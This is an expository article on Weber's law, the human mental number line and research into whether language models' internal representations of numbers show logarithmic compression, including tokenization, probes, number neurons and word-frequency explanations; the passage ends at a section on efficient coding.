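# Weber-like number effects in language models and what fitted number-line models reveal

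## Weber's law, the mental number line and how language models read numbers

Weber's law is the finding that the smallest difference a person can notice between two magnitudes is a constant fraction of their size. It comes from nineteenth-century experiments on the senses, but something like it also holds for numbers. Adults take longer to decide which of two digits is larger when the digits are close in value or both large. Psychologists usually explain this with a "mental number line" on which larger numbers are closer together. In the 2020s researchers began to report similar patterns in large language models, which are neural networks that learn by predicting text and are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT. The patterns appear in the models' similarity ratings for pairs of numbers, in their accuracy when comparing numbers and in their internal activations, but researchers disagree about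 the cause.

### Weber's law and the logarithmic scale

Suppose a person can just tell a weight of 105 grams from one of 100 grams. Ernst Heinrich Weber, a German physiologist, found that the 5-gram margin will not be enough at 200 grams, where the same person needs about 10. The noticeable difference doubles with the weight, and the ratio stays at 5%. With S for the size of the stimulus and ΔS for the smallest noticeable change,

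ΔS / S = k.

The constant k is the Weber fraction, the relative difference at which an observer can tell two magnitudes apart at a set level of accuracy. A smaller fraction means finer discrimination. The law is an approximation that fails for very faint stimuli and, for some senses, is also less accurate for very strong ones.

Weber's law covers only which differences people notice. Gustav Fechner, Weber's student, wanted a scale for the strength of the sensation itself, and got one by assuming that every just-noticeable step adds the same amount of sensation. If a small step dS adds dψ = c · dS/S, then summing the steps upward from a starting level S₀ gives

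ψ = c · ln(S / S₀).

On this logarithmic scale, each doubling adds the same amount, about 0.69c, whether from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Fechner never measured whether just-noticeable steps feel equal, and later psychologists doubted that they do. In 1957 S. S. Stevens proposed a power law instead, ψ = a · S^β, and fitted it to people's direct ratings of intensity. When the exponent β is below 1, both curves show compression, meaning that spacing shrinks as magnitudes grow, and they can look much alike over a short range.

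### How people compare two digits

Educated adults almost never get "which is larger, 3 or 7?" wrong, so the useful measurement is how long they take to answer. In *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, Moyer and Landauer (1967) proposed that people might compare digits as they compare lengths or weights, look up a stored answer for each pair, or perform some digital computation, such as counting the space between the two values. They found that response times fell as the numerical difference grew. A simple lookup table would not predict this distance effect. The times also fitted an equation that the psychologist A. T. Welford had proposed for judgments of physical magnitudes.

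J. M. Parkman reported in 1971 that response times also rise with the smaller digit of the pair. So at a fixed distance, two small numbers are easier to compare than two large ones, which is called the size effect. Parkman explained this with an internal counter rather than a number line. The counter starts at zero and stops when it reaches the smaller digit, and the person picks the other digit.

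Counting could even produce an apparent distance effect, because single-digit pairs that lie further apart have a lower minimum on average. Banks, Fujii and Kayra-Stuart (1976), in *Semantic Congruity Effects in Comparative Judgments of Magnitudes of Digits*, calculated that the smaller digit averages 4.5 for pairs that differ by 1, 4 for pairs that differ by 2, and 3.5 for pairs that differ by 3. Moyer and Landauer (1973), in *Determinants of reaction time for digit inequality judgments*, reanalysed Parkman's data and found them consistent with their own account. Banks and colleagues tested all 21 pairs of the digits 1 to 9 that differ by 1, 2 or 3, and found average times of 613, 577 and 566 milliseconds respectively. When they dropped three pairs so that distance and minimum varied independently, both still had an effect.

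A third description absorbs most of the other two. The ratio effect is the finding that ease of comparison depends on the larger number divided by the smaller. Widening a gap raises the ratio, and sliding a fixed gap upward lowers it. Take 1 vs 2 and 8 vs 9. The difference is 1 in both cases, but the ratios are 2 and 1.125, and on a logarithmic scale the distances are

ln 2 − ln 1 = 0.69 and ln 9 − ln 8 = 0.12.

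On a logarithmic scale, 1 and 2 are nearly six times further apart than 8 and 9, and as far apart as 8 and 16. Human response times also differ between the first two pairs, though less dramatically. In a study by Banks and colleagues, people told to choose the larger digit took 545 milliseconds for 1 vs 2 and 590 milliseconds for 8 vs 9.

### The mental number line and the sense of quantity

In this literature, a number line is a one-dimensional ordering of number representations. To decide which of two numbers is larger, a person locates both on the line and picks the one further along. Logarithmic spacing produces both a distance effect and a size effect, whereas an evenly spaced line with equal noise everywhere would produce only the distance effect, since 1 and 2 would be as far apart as 8 and 9.

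The fullest mathematical version comes from Dehaene (2007), in *Symbols and quantities in parietal cortex*. Each time a person meets a quantity n, its position on the line is a random draw from a bell curve centred on ln(n). The width of the curve, w, is the same for every n. The person compares two such draws. For two quantities in the ratio r, the chance of a correct answer is then

P = Φ( ln r / (√2 · w) ),

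where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the √2 is there because both positions are noisy. Dehaene puts w for adults at roughly 0.15 to 0.20. With w at 0.17, the formula gives about 69% correct for 16 dots against 18, and 99.8% for 16 against 32. It gives 69% again for 160 against 180, because only the ratio enters, and that is Weber's law. An evenly spaced line whose noise grows in proportion to n makes practically the same predictions.

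The dots in those examples show numerosity, which is how many items a set contains. A numeral is a written number that names it, such as "47" or "forty-seven". People can judge numerosity roughly without counting, and psychologists attribute this to an approximate number system that does not depend on language. Infants can distinguish sets in a 3:2 ratio at nine months but not at six. Macaque monkeys have neurons that fire most for a preferred number of dots, and their response curves are symmetrical when plotted on a logarithmic number axis. When the Munduruku of the Amazon, whose language has very few number words, compare sets of dots, their performance depends on the ratio in the same way as that of French adults. A separate, more exact system may handle sets of one to three items, but this is disputed.

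*The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) summarises the triple-code model of human number processing, in which a number can be represented as digits, words or an analog magnitude, and the analog form supports comparison. On this account, people respond to "8" and "9" with Weber-like timing because they convert the symbols into approximate quantities. It is less certain how closely the number line for symbols resembles the one for dots. Dehaene offers evidence, which he labels speculative, that learning number symbols makes the line more precise and shifts it from logarithmic towards linear spacing.

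### From numeral to hidden state

A text-only language model receives numbers as numerals, not as sets of dots or numerical values. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, the units the model operates on, and a numeral may be one token or several.

Most tokenizers derive from byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters, merges the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a body of text into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. This splits numbers haphazardly. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) notes that such a tokenizer may give 710 its own token but split 711. Developers have since set rules for splitting numbers. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026), Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent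 open-weight GPT models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that Qwen3 mostly splits decimals character by character, while Olmo3 mainly groups the digits in threes on each side of the point, so 12.345 becomes six tokens in Qwen3 and three in Olmo3.

The convention decides whether a step of one in value is also a step in length. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) gives the token counts around 10 and 100:

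| Model family | 9 | 10 | 99 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma, Qwen | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Mistral, Phi | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Mistral and Phi use one more token per number than Gemma and Qwen because they put a token for the leading space in front. Such tokenization details affect performance. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. Adding commas changes the split to 8, 302 and 080, which lines up with place value. Singh and Strouse found that this change alone raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on long additions from 75.6% to 97.8%.

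The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) adjusted during training. The design does not place the embedding of 153 near that of 154. Dutulescu and colleagues stress that the two tokens are separate vocabulary entries, and any relation between them has to come from how they occur in text. Each embedding then passes through a series of layers, a few dozen in a mid-sized model, and each layer transforms the vector using information from earlier tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, each hidden state consists of 4,096 numbers.

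When a numeral spans several tokens, researchers generally examine the hidden state at the last one. In most current models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so if "47" is split into "4" and "7", the model computes the hidden state at "4" without using the "7".

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) illustrates the usual procedure. Cacioli placed 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in five neutral sentences, such as one stating that the number is a quantity. At each layer, Cacioli averaged each number's hidden states over the five sentences, then computed the distance between each of the 325 pairs of numbers. The pattern of these distances is the representational geometry. Of the 26 numbers, 25 are single tokens in Llama-3 and none is in Mistral, so a geometry that appears in both models is harder to attribute to token count alone.

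There are two common ways to measure closeness. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It disregards the length of the vectors. Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, takes length into account. Cacioli used both.

A probe is a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the entries of a hidden state, that a researcher fits on some numerals and tests on others. It estimates one quantity from the hidden state, whereas geometric methods compare whole vectors. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained probes to predict the logarithm of a numeral's value. The best probe for Mistral-7B recovered the value with a median error of 2.3% on artificial prompts and an error of 19% on text from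 scientific papers. Testing on new numerals is essential because a probe has as many weights as the hidden state has entries, so it can fit a small set of numbers perfectly. Cacioli had 4,096 weights and only 26 numbers, and got a perfect fit at every layer, which is not evidence that the layers encode the numbers' values. Even a good probe shows only that the information is present, and Yuchi and colleagues say that their probes do not reveal how a model uses it.

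### What can stand in for reaction time

The human effects are mostly differences in reaction time, and a language model has no comparable reaction time. It runs the same stack of layers for every token, whether it is comparing 1 with 9 or 8 with 9. Researchers therefore measure something else and add a linking assumption about how that measurement relates to difficulty.

In *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023) used the similarity of hidden states as a proxy for response time. They took the numbers 1 to 9, as digits and as words, and assumed that two numbers would take longer to tell apart if their representations had a higher cosine similarity. This measure is easy to compute at every layer, but the models never had to pick the larger number. The assumption is plausible if models compare numbers as the number-line account says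 humans do, with nearby points hard to separate, but a model that compares numbers digit by digit might not work like that.

Answer probabilities come closer to behaviour. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and researchers can treat a narrow margin between the right and wrong answers as a sign of hesitation. On easy questions, the margin may be uninformative. When *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-3 directly on pairs of numbers, the model gave the right answer too high a probability for any distance effect to show. Margins can also depend on irrelevant features of the answer, such as its length in tokens. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* averages over the tokens of each answer to reduce that problem.

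Error rates need the fewest assumptions, but they are only useful if the models make errors. Yuchi and colleagues found that models compared two numerals in the same notation with 100% accuracy, so there was no error curve to fit. When the researchers mixed notations, as in comparing 5.7 × 10² with 580, open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 50% and 70%. But two of those models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, almost always chose the second number regardless of its value, so their errors are weak evidence of which pairs are hard.

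The last option is to ask the model to rate how similar two numbers are. In 1975 Roger Shepard and colleagues recovered a logarithmic scale from people's similarity ratings, whether the numbers appeared as dots, digits or words. The linking assumption is that a rating draws on the same representation as a comparison would, which is open to doubt for language models. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) found that models' ratings blend logarithmic distance with edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. By edit distance, 100 is closer to 900 (one change) than to 99 (three changes).

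These measures can disagree within a single model. In Yuchi and colleagues' mixed-notation task, a probe on the hidden states of Qwen3-8B picked the larger number 98.9% of the time, while the model itself answered correctly 70% of the time. For Llama-2-7B, the figures were 98.4% and 50.8%. A Weber-like curve in a model's activations therefore may not predict its answers.

### From the law to the representation

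Psychologists had a related difficulty with people. Banks and colleagues reproduced the distance and size effects with a model whose comparison step uses only coarse verbal-style codes. The model codes each digit as "large" or "small" relative to a cutoff that varies from trial to trial and tends to fall among the low digits. The person can answer immediately if the two codes differ but needs a slower second step if they match. Digits that are far apart fall on opposite sides of the cutoff more often, which produces the distance effect, and so do small digits, which produces the size effect. The model still needs a compressed scale to place the cutoff, but logarithmic, power and exponential versions of that scale fitted the response times almost equally well. The model also predicted, as rival models had not, that people would choose the larger of 8 and 9 faster than the smaller. They took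 590 milliseconds to choose the larger and 694 to choose the smaller.

Attila Krajcsi's 2016 experiments, described in the Psychonomic Society's *More than a line*, suggest that people compare dot patterns and digits differently. With dot patterns, people who showed a strong distance effect also showed a strong size effect, as expected if both effects come from a single number line. With digits, the two effects were uncorrelated. Krajcsi suggested that the distance effect for digits comes from associations between their meanings, and that the size effect arises because people see small digits more often.

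Number effects in language models are at least as open to alternative explanations. A model might have learned a compressed number line from text, but the same curves might instead reflect how often each number occurs, how its digits are spelled, or an exact code that only looks compressed under the chosen measure. This leaves open whether a model whose responses to numbers follow the same law as a person's also represents numbers the same way.

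## The view that models have learned a compressed number line

The most direct explanation for Weber-like effects in a language model is that the model has learned from text a number line much like the one psychologists attribute to people. Shah and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the mental number line is latent in the statistical structure of language, where a learner, human or machine, can pick it up. If so, there is less need to assume that the brain has special built-in circuitry for it.

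A model could learn the order of numbers even if the text never spells it out. A child can be 7 or 8 and a meeting can last 40 or 45 minutes, so a model that predicts the surrounding words gains little by representing such close numbers very differently. The numbers 7 and 700 appear in less similar contexts. Training could therefore arrange numbers by size, and it might place large numbers closer together than small ones, because replacing 3 with 4 usually changes a sentence more than replacing 803 with 804.

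### Early evidence from the numbers 1 to 9

Shah and colleagues tested six models that were standard at the time: BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, GPT-2, T5 and BART. The versions they used have 110 to 140 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. They presented the numbers 1 to 9 as digits, lowercase words and capitalised words, all of which were single tokens. At every layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the hidden states for each of the 36 pairs of numbers, and they treated high similarity as a proxy for a slow response.

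They rescaled the similarities to run from 0 to 1 and fitted one curve for each effect. For the distance effect, they averaged all pairs with the same difference and fitted a straight line to the eight averages. For the size effect, they averaged all pairs with the same smaller number and again fitted a straight line, although this mixes near and far pairs (the average for 1 covers everything from 1 vs 2 to 1 vs 9, and the average for 8 covers only 8 vs 9). For the ratio effect, they fitted a falling exponential to the similarity s as a function of r, the larger number divided by the smaller:

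s = a · e^(−b·r) + c.

They scored each fit by R², the share of the variation that the curve accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. These are the averages over all layers and models:

| Effect | Lowercase words | Capitalised words | Digits | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.941 | 0.946 | 0.965 | 0.950 |
| Size | 0.596 | 0.519 | 0.842 | 0.654 |
| Ratio | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.808 | 0.789 |

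The distance effect was strong in every model and format. The size effect was strong only for digits, which fits the view poorly, because "four" and "4" should behave alike if the models place both on the same number line. From the first layer to the twelfth, the average fit fell from 0.963 to 0.914 for distance and rose from 0.597 to 0.708 for size. Versions of the same models with about three times as many weights did no better, with average fits of 0.927 for distance, 0.595 for size and 0.727 for ratio.

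Shah and colleagues also tried to recover the line itself with multidimensional scaling, which places items so that the gaps between them match a table of distances as closely as possible. They allowed only one dimension, then correlated the positions of the nine numbers with ln 1 to ln 9. The average correlation was 0.56, and the best, for GPT-2 with digits, was 0.83. Both are low, since nine evenly spaced points in the right order would correlate at 0.95 with the same logarithmic positions. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from numbers that are out of order rather than from too little compression. The numbers most out of place were 2 and 9. The researchers noted that 9 has a special role in bargain prices, but left the anomalies for future work.

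### A distance effect in GPT-3's confidence

Later in 2023, Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge looked for human cognitive effects in the answers of text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, they replaced reaction time with the model's confidence, defined as

confidence = P(right answer) / (P("yes") + P("no")).

Because direct questions about two numbers were too easy, the prompt first set x to one number and y to another, then asked whether x was less or greater than y. The model gives the same probabilities every time it gets the same prompt, so the researchers used 120 variations of the question for each of the 36 pairs in place of many participants. Over these 4,320 queries, the model's confidence rose with the distance between the numbers. It also rose with distance for hundreds, from "one hundred" to "nine hundred", and for the sizes of animals.

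The researchers considered two other causes. One was that the tokens for similar items lie close together in the embedding space. They judged that this could not be the only cause, because the effect for animals persisted when they put spaces between the letters, which broke up the usual tokens. The other was how often numbers are compared in text. They expected internet text to compare neighbouring numbers more often than distant ones, which should make neighbours easier to compare, not harder, but they did not check this against a body of text. They concluded that GPT-3 has "some kind of a 'mental number line'".

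The experiment does not show whether such a line is compressed, because the researchers did not test the size effect. GPT-3's confidence was also higher for hundreds than for single digits, although 100 and 200 are as far apart on a logarithmic line as 1 and 2. GPT-3 showed no distance effect for letters of the alphabet, and the effect was reversed for months, with confidence highest for adjacent months.

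More recent work clarifies when a distance effect is evidence of a stored ordering. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared orderings that a model learned in training, such as countries by population, with new orderings given in a prompt. The new orderings ranked named people by height, and the prompt gave only the relations between neighbours. In 15 of the 18 models, accuracy rose with distance for familiar orderings and fell with distance for new ones. Forty human participants, who learned one ordering in the lab and were then given new ones, showed the same reversal.

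Russin and colleagues explain the rise in accuracy with distance by proposing that the learner has already built up positions for the items and can compare them in a single step. Distant positions are harder to confuse. With a new ordering, the learner has to chain the relations together, and a longer chain has more chances for error. On this account, the distance effect for numbers is a sign of order stored in the model's weights, as the number-line view requires. But the account does not obviously explain GPT-3's results for months, since their order is also very familiar from the training text. It also requires only noisy positions in the right order, with any spacing, compressed or not.

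### The same arrangement in different tasks

If a model has a general number line, that line should persist when the context changes. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) tested this in *The Representational Geometry of Number* by putting the numbers 1 to 9 into sentences about how many apples someone has, which of two numbers is bigger or smaller, sums and products, which number comes next or before, and whether a number is odd or prime. They wrote five sentences per task. They took the numbers' hidden states from four models without instruction tuning (the later training that teaches a model to follow requests): BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math, a Qwen2.5 model trained further on mathematical text.

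Hu and colleagues fitted the distance, size and ratio effects in the same way as Shah and colleagues, but left out the sentences about odd and prime numbers because those had a different structure. BERT and Qwen2.5-Math, which they present as representative, both showed nearly perfect distance and ratio effects. Only the size effect distinguishes a compressed number line from an evenly spaced one. It was stable across tasks in BERT, but in Qwen2.5-Math it appeared for "bigger than" and the next number and not for "smaller than" or the previous number. Hu and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-Math prioritizes logical structure over general magnitude. BERT is also far older and smaller, so the contrast may not come from the mathematical training.

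The stronger result concerns the arrangement of the numbers. Suppose X holds the nine hidden states from one task and Y the nine from another. Procrustes analysis shifts, rotates and rescales X until it lies as close to Y as possible, and the mismatch that remains is the disparity:

M² = min ‖ s·X·R + 1·tᵀ − Y ‖²,

where s is the rescaling, R the rotation and t the shift. A disparity of 0 means that the two sets of points have exactly the same shape. The average between tasks was about 0.010. When the researchers shuffled which number was which, the disparity rose to between 0.077 and 0.273.

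So the numbers keep their relative positions across tasks, even though the tasks occupy different parts of the space. In Qwen2.5-Math, the main directions of variation for one task usually captured less than 20% of the variation in another. The model also kept magnitude separate from other properties of a number. The direction separating odd from even numbers was nearly perpendicular to the direction of magnitude, at 88.8 degrees. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shared structure is a learned adaptation to the data and not necessarily innate. Procrustes analysis alone cannot show that this structure is a logarithmic line, because any arrangement that stayed the same across tasks would have a low disparity.

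### Spacing from 1 to 1,000

Between 1 and 9, logarithmic and even spacing are hard to tell apart. A wider range separates them. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) had already reported compression after reducing hidden states to a single dimension, and Cacioli set logarithmic spacing against specific alternatives using 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. At each layer, Cacioli fitted three formulas for the distance d between the hidden states of numbers n₁ and n₂:

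- linear: d = a + b · |n₁ − n₂|
- logarithmic: d = a + b · |ln n₁ − ln n₂|
- power: d = a + b · |n₁^β − n₂^β|

The power formula becomes the linear one at β = 1 and approaches the logarithmic one as β nears 0. Cacioli compared the fits by R² and by the Akaike information criterion, which penalises a formula for each extra fitted parameter.

Cacioli then used representational similarity analysis, which compares a table of the measured distances between the 26 numbers with a table of the distances a theory predicts. The analysis ranks the entries in each table from smallest to largest and correlates the ranks. For example, the logarithmic table gives 1 vs 10 the same rank as 100 vs 1,000, while the linear table ranks 1 vs 10 near the bottom and 100 vs 1,000 near the top.

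Cacioli used a Mantel test, shuffling the labels of the numbers 10,000 times and counting how often a shuffled table matched the theory as well as the real one did. An ordinary significance test would exaggerate the evidence, because the 325 distances come from only 26 numbers and a single odd hidden state distorts 25 of those distances.

Cacioli fixed the criteria before collecting the data. A layer passed if its measured distances correlated better with the logarithmic table than with the linear one, if the Mantel test gave p < 0.017, and if the logarithmic formula fit better by the Akaike criterion. In both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, all 16 layers in the second half of the network passed, with cosine and with Euclidean distance. In Llama's best layers, measured by cosine distance, the logarithmic formula had an R² of 0.83 to 0.88, and the linear formula 0.14 to 0.32.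 The rank correlations were 0.93 to 0.96 for the logarithmic table and 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear one. Cacioli ran the same analysis on durations and physical distances. Across both models and all three kinds of quantity, the correlation with the logarithmic table was at least 0.68 in every layer in the second half of the network.

The fitted exponent β was about 0.01 for numbers in both models. At that value, the gap between 100 and 1,000 is only 5% wider than the gap between 1 and 10, whereas with even spacing it would be 100 times as wide. Cacioli points out that this is more compression than in any human sense. The exponent for brightness, for example, is about 0.33. The result is less surprising when compared with Dehaene's model of the human number line, which is also logarithmic.

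In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli tested Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Logarithmic spacing again beat linear spacing at all 14 of the later layers, with β again at 0.01, but the fit was clearly weaker. Excluding the last layer, which Cacioli suspected was an artefact, the rank correlation reached at most 0.79 and R² at most 0.54, which leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained. Cacioli suggests that Qwen's slightly shorter hidden states (3,584 entries instead of 4,096) may be responsible, but the difference seems small for so large a drop. Qwen's splitting of numbers into single digits is not an obvious explanation either, since Mistral does the same.

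For this view to hold, the line must also come from learning language, not from later training to answer questions. Llama-3-8B provides good evidence that it does. Before instruction tuning, the model had an R² of 0.88 and a rank correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.86 and 0.94 for the tuned version, so the compressed arrangement was in place once the model had learned to predict text.

A number line also needs noise to produce Weber's law, and in this respect the models look less human. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026) used the same hidden states to measure how much each number's representation varies from one sentence to another. It tested for scalar variability, in which spread grows in proportion to the number, and found that spread shrank slightly instead. Scalar variability is arguably the wrong benchmark, because a logarithmic line like Dehaene's needs only constant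 spread. However, spread along the main number axis also fell, as n to a power between −0.09 and −0.21 depending on the model, so at 1,000 it would be between about a quarter and just over half of its value at 1. If variation between sentences acts like noise in a comparison, large numbers should be easier to tell apart than Weber's law predicts. The measure is a rough stand-in for noise because it uses only five sentences.

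### Single neurons, larger models and a model that never read text

Distances between hidden states mix together everything that a model encodes about a number, so evidence for magnitude in particular has to come from elsewhere. The probes that Yuchi and colleagues trained are one source. Each probe has a set of weights w and a constant b, chosen to minimise

Σ (log₂ x − h·w − b)² + λ · |w|²,

where x is the value of a numeral, h is its hidden state, and the term with λ discourages large weights that would merely memorise the training examples. The probes worked well on numerals they had not been fitted to, so there is a direction in the hidden states along which a model's numbers lie roughly in logarithmic order. The researchers chose the logarithm in advance, however, and success with it does not rule out other scales.

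Single artificial neurons provide further evidence. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for counterparts of the macaque number neurons in 17 language models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They presented the numbers 1 to 40 in a short sentence and recorded how strongly each neuron responded. In every model, the best neuron's response correlated with the number on examples that the researchers had not used to select it, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.98. This extends the evidence for magnitude coding to models much smaller and much larger than the 7-to-8-billion-parameter models that Cacioli tested.

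Whether the neurons resembled those of macaques depended on how the researchers selected them. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by their linear correlation with the number, they found only neurons whose response rises or falls steadily, because a neuron that peaks at 20 has little linear correlation with the number. When they used a criterion that allowed for a peak, they found peaked neurons in every model. Among the 30 best-tuned neurons, peaked ones were common in Llama, Phi and Mistral models and rare or absent in Qwen models.

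Wu and colleagues then compared each peaked neuron's responses to digits with its responses to number words. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, the two correlated at 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. This suggests that the peaked neurons partly encode quantity independently of its written form, although the margin was modest in one of the Mistral models. In Qwen3-14B the correlation was 0.01. Three separate studies have now found weaker support for the view in the Qwen family, with an uneven size effect, a poorer logarithmic fit and less agreement between digits and words.

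A different kind of experiment raises doubts about the role of language. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, trained a 300-million-parameter model entirely on artificial sequences from randomly generated programs. The sequences share some statistical properties with text but contain no real words. The researchers then prompted the model with thousands of solved comparisons between three-digit numerals, followed by a new pair. After 8,192 examples, it chose the larger number 97% of the time when one number was half the other, but only 68% of the time when the ratio was 14 to 15. On a second task, judging whether the sum of two numbers exceeded a third, accuracy fell similarly, from 93% to 62%.

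These results support the idea that a general learner can acquire ratio-dependent comparison without a built-in sense of number. They fit less well with the idea that the number line is implicit in language, because this model learned about numerals from the prompt, not from sentences about ages and prices. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich did not look for a number line inside the model. The model reads numerals one character at a time, and it would also do worse on close pairs if it had only learned to compare leading digits, because close pairs more often share a first digit.

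### What the view predicts

The view contains two claims. The weaker is that models arrange numbers along a compressed line, which fits to hidden states can test directly. The stronger is that models also judge quantities by their positions on that line, as people are thought to do. A model could arrange numbers this way and still compare them by some other method, so the stronger claim needs separate evidence.

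If models have learned a compressed number line, their errors and uncertainty when comparing two numbers should follow the ratio between them, and it should make little difference whether a quantity appears as "36" or as "three dozen". Models with similar geometry should also behave similarly. Cacioli's results are evidence against this last prediction, since Llama and Mistral had similar geometry but only Llama's answers depended mainly on the ratio.

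The stronger claim also implies that shifting a hidden state along the number direction should make the model treat the number as larger or smaller, and that shifts of the same length in random directions should have much less effect. On a logarithmic line, a shift of fixed length multiplies a number by a constant factor, so a shift that turns 10 into 20 should turn 100 into 200, not 110. The effects should also be largest in the layers where the line is clearest, but Cacioli found the largest effects in early layers, where the line is faint.

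Finally, a line that represents quantity should work without numerals. If a model estimates how many words are in a list or how many objects are in a picture, the spread of its estimates should grow in proportion to the true number, and its comparisons of two quantities should depend on their ratio. Neither has to happen if the line orders only written numbers. *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* (2025) reports that distance and ratio effects emerged in ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, during training, so neural networks can develop the relevant structure from images alone. In a language model that reads only text, any sense of quantity must come from sequences of tokens.

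## The view that the compression comes from how often numbers appear in text

Small numbers appear in text far more often than large ones, so a model's training data contains many more instances of 3 than of 803. On this view, that imbalance causes the compression, because the model learns to distinguish common numbers more finely than rare ones. The explanation doesn't require anything about quantity itself to favour small numbers, and if large numbers were more common, the compression would run the other way.

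### Small numbers are common and large ones are rare

Dehaene and Mehler (1992), in *Cross-Linguistic Regularities in the Frequency of Number Words*, examined how often numerals and ordinals (such as "third") occur in seven languages. Frequency fell as the numbers grew, apart from local peaks at reference numbers such as 10, 12, 15, 20, 50 and 100. The frequency of number words falls roughly as 1/n², so "two" would be about 25 times as common as "ten" if "ten" had no peak. Dehaene and Mehler considered four explanations: sampling artefacts, regularities of notation, biases in the environment, and limits on how people represent numbers. If the last explanation is right, people's compressed number line has shaped the text that models learn from.

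The frequency of numbers written in digits falls more gradually with size. Cacioli counted 6,046,515 integers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 documents from OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages. Their frequency fell roughly as n^(−0.773), so each tenfold increase in size made a number about six times rarer. The leading digits also matched Benford's law to within one or two percentage points. Under that law, about 30% of numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9.

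Frequency does not decline smoothly as numbers get larger. According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), round numbers, common dates and small integers dominate the numbers in training text. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) infers from the lengths of number embeddings that 1800 and 2000 are also common and that mid-range values are relatively rare. These exceptions help distinguish the effects of a number's frequency from those of its size.

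Frequency also affects how well models do arithmetic. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) tested GPT-J-6B and two smaller GPT-Neo models. Their training text is public, so the researchers could count how often each number occurred in it. Cacioli summarises the result as a strong link between those counts and the models' accuracy in numerical reasoning.

### Weber's law in the use of number words

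The contexts in which a number word appears may carry more information than how often it appears. Rinaldi and Marelli (2019), in *The use of number words in natural language obeys Weber's law*, studied these contexts with word embeddings from a small neural network. The network learned to predict each word in a 2.8-billion-word English corpus from the two words on either side, which produced a 400-dimensional vector for each word. Words that fit the same contexts get similar vectors, even if they never occur together. Rinaldi and Marelli used the vectors for "two" to "twenty" and left out "one" because it is often a pronoun.

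For the distance effect, the distance between two vectors, measured as 1 minus their cosine similarity, correlated at 0.76 with the numerical difference over the 171 pairs. Phrases such as "two or three" might have produced this, but the correlation was still 0.74 after controlling for how often the two words shared a sentence. For the size effect, the variance of the entries within each vector, which was treated as a sign of imprecise use, correlated at 0.82 with the size of the number.

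A regression that predicted the ratio between two numbers from the vector distance and the two variances had an R² of 0.80. The same method gave only 0.25 for months, and 0.11 or 0.37 for days of the week, depending on whether the week started on Monday or Sunday. The ratio effect appeared in all nine languages tested, including Chinese, Hindi and Esperanto.

Rinaldi and Marelli conclude that the approximate number system influences how people talk about quantities. Their results also support the view that text statistics are enough to produce ratio-dependent structure, because a simple network learned it from text alone.

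It is less clear how much of that structure goes beyond frequency. When Rinaldi and Marelli predicted the ratio from nothing but the log frequencies of the two words, R² was already 0.77. It rose to 0.83 when they added the vector distance and to 0.85 with both variances as well. The high starting point is to be expected. If frequency follows a power law, f(n) = C · n^(−a), then

ln f(n₁) − ln f(n₂) = a · (ln n₂ − ln n₁).

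The difference in log frequency between two numbers is proportional to the logarithm of their ratio. Anything that tracks how common a number is will therefore look like a logarithmic number line, even if it has nothing to do with quantity.

Larger numbers may have higher variance in their embeddings simply because they are rarer. When a vector's entries average about zero, their variance is proportional to the vector's squared length, and *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* cites earlier evidence that rarer tokens generally have longer embeddings. Cosine distance ignores length, so the rise from 0.77 to 0.83 is better evidence that the contexts of number words carry information about numerical size.

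### How efficient coding turns frequency into spacing

Frequency could also shape a genuine number line. Efficient coding is the theory that a system with limited capacity gives the most resolution to the values that occur most often. Simon Laughlin used it in 1981 to explain the responses of neurons in the fly's visual system, and Wu and colleagues derive a version for numbers in language models.

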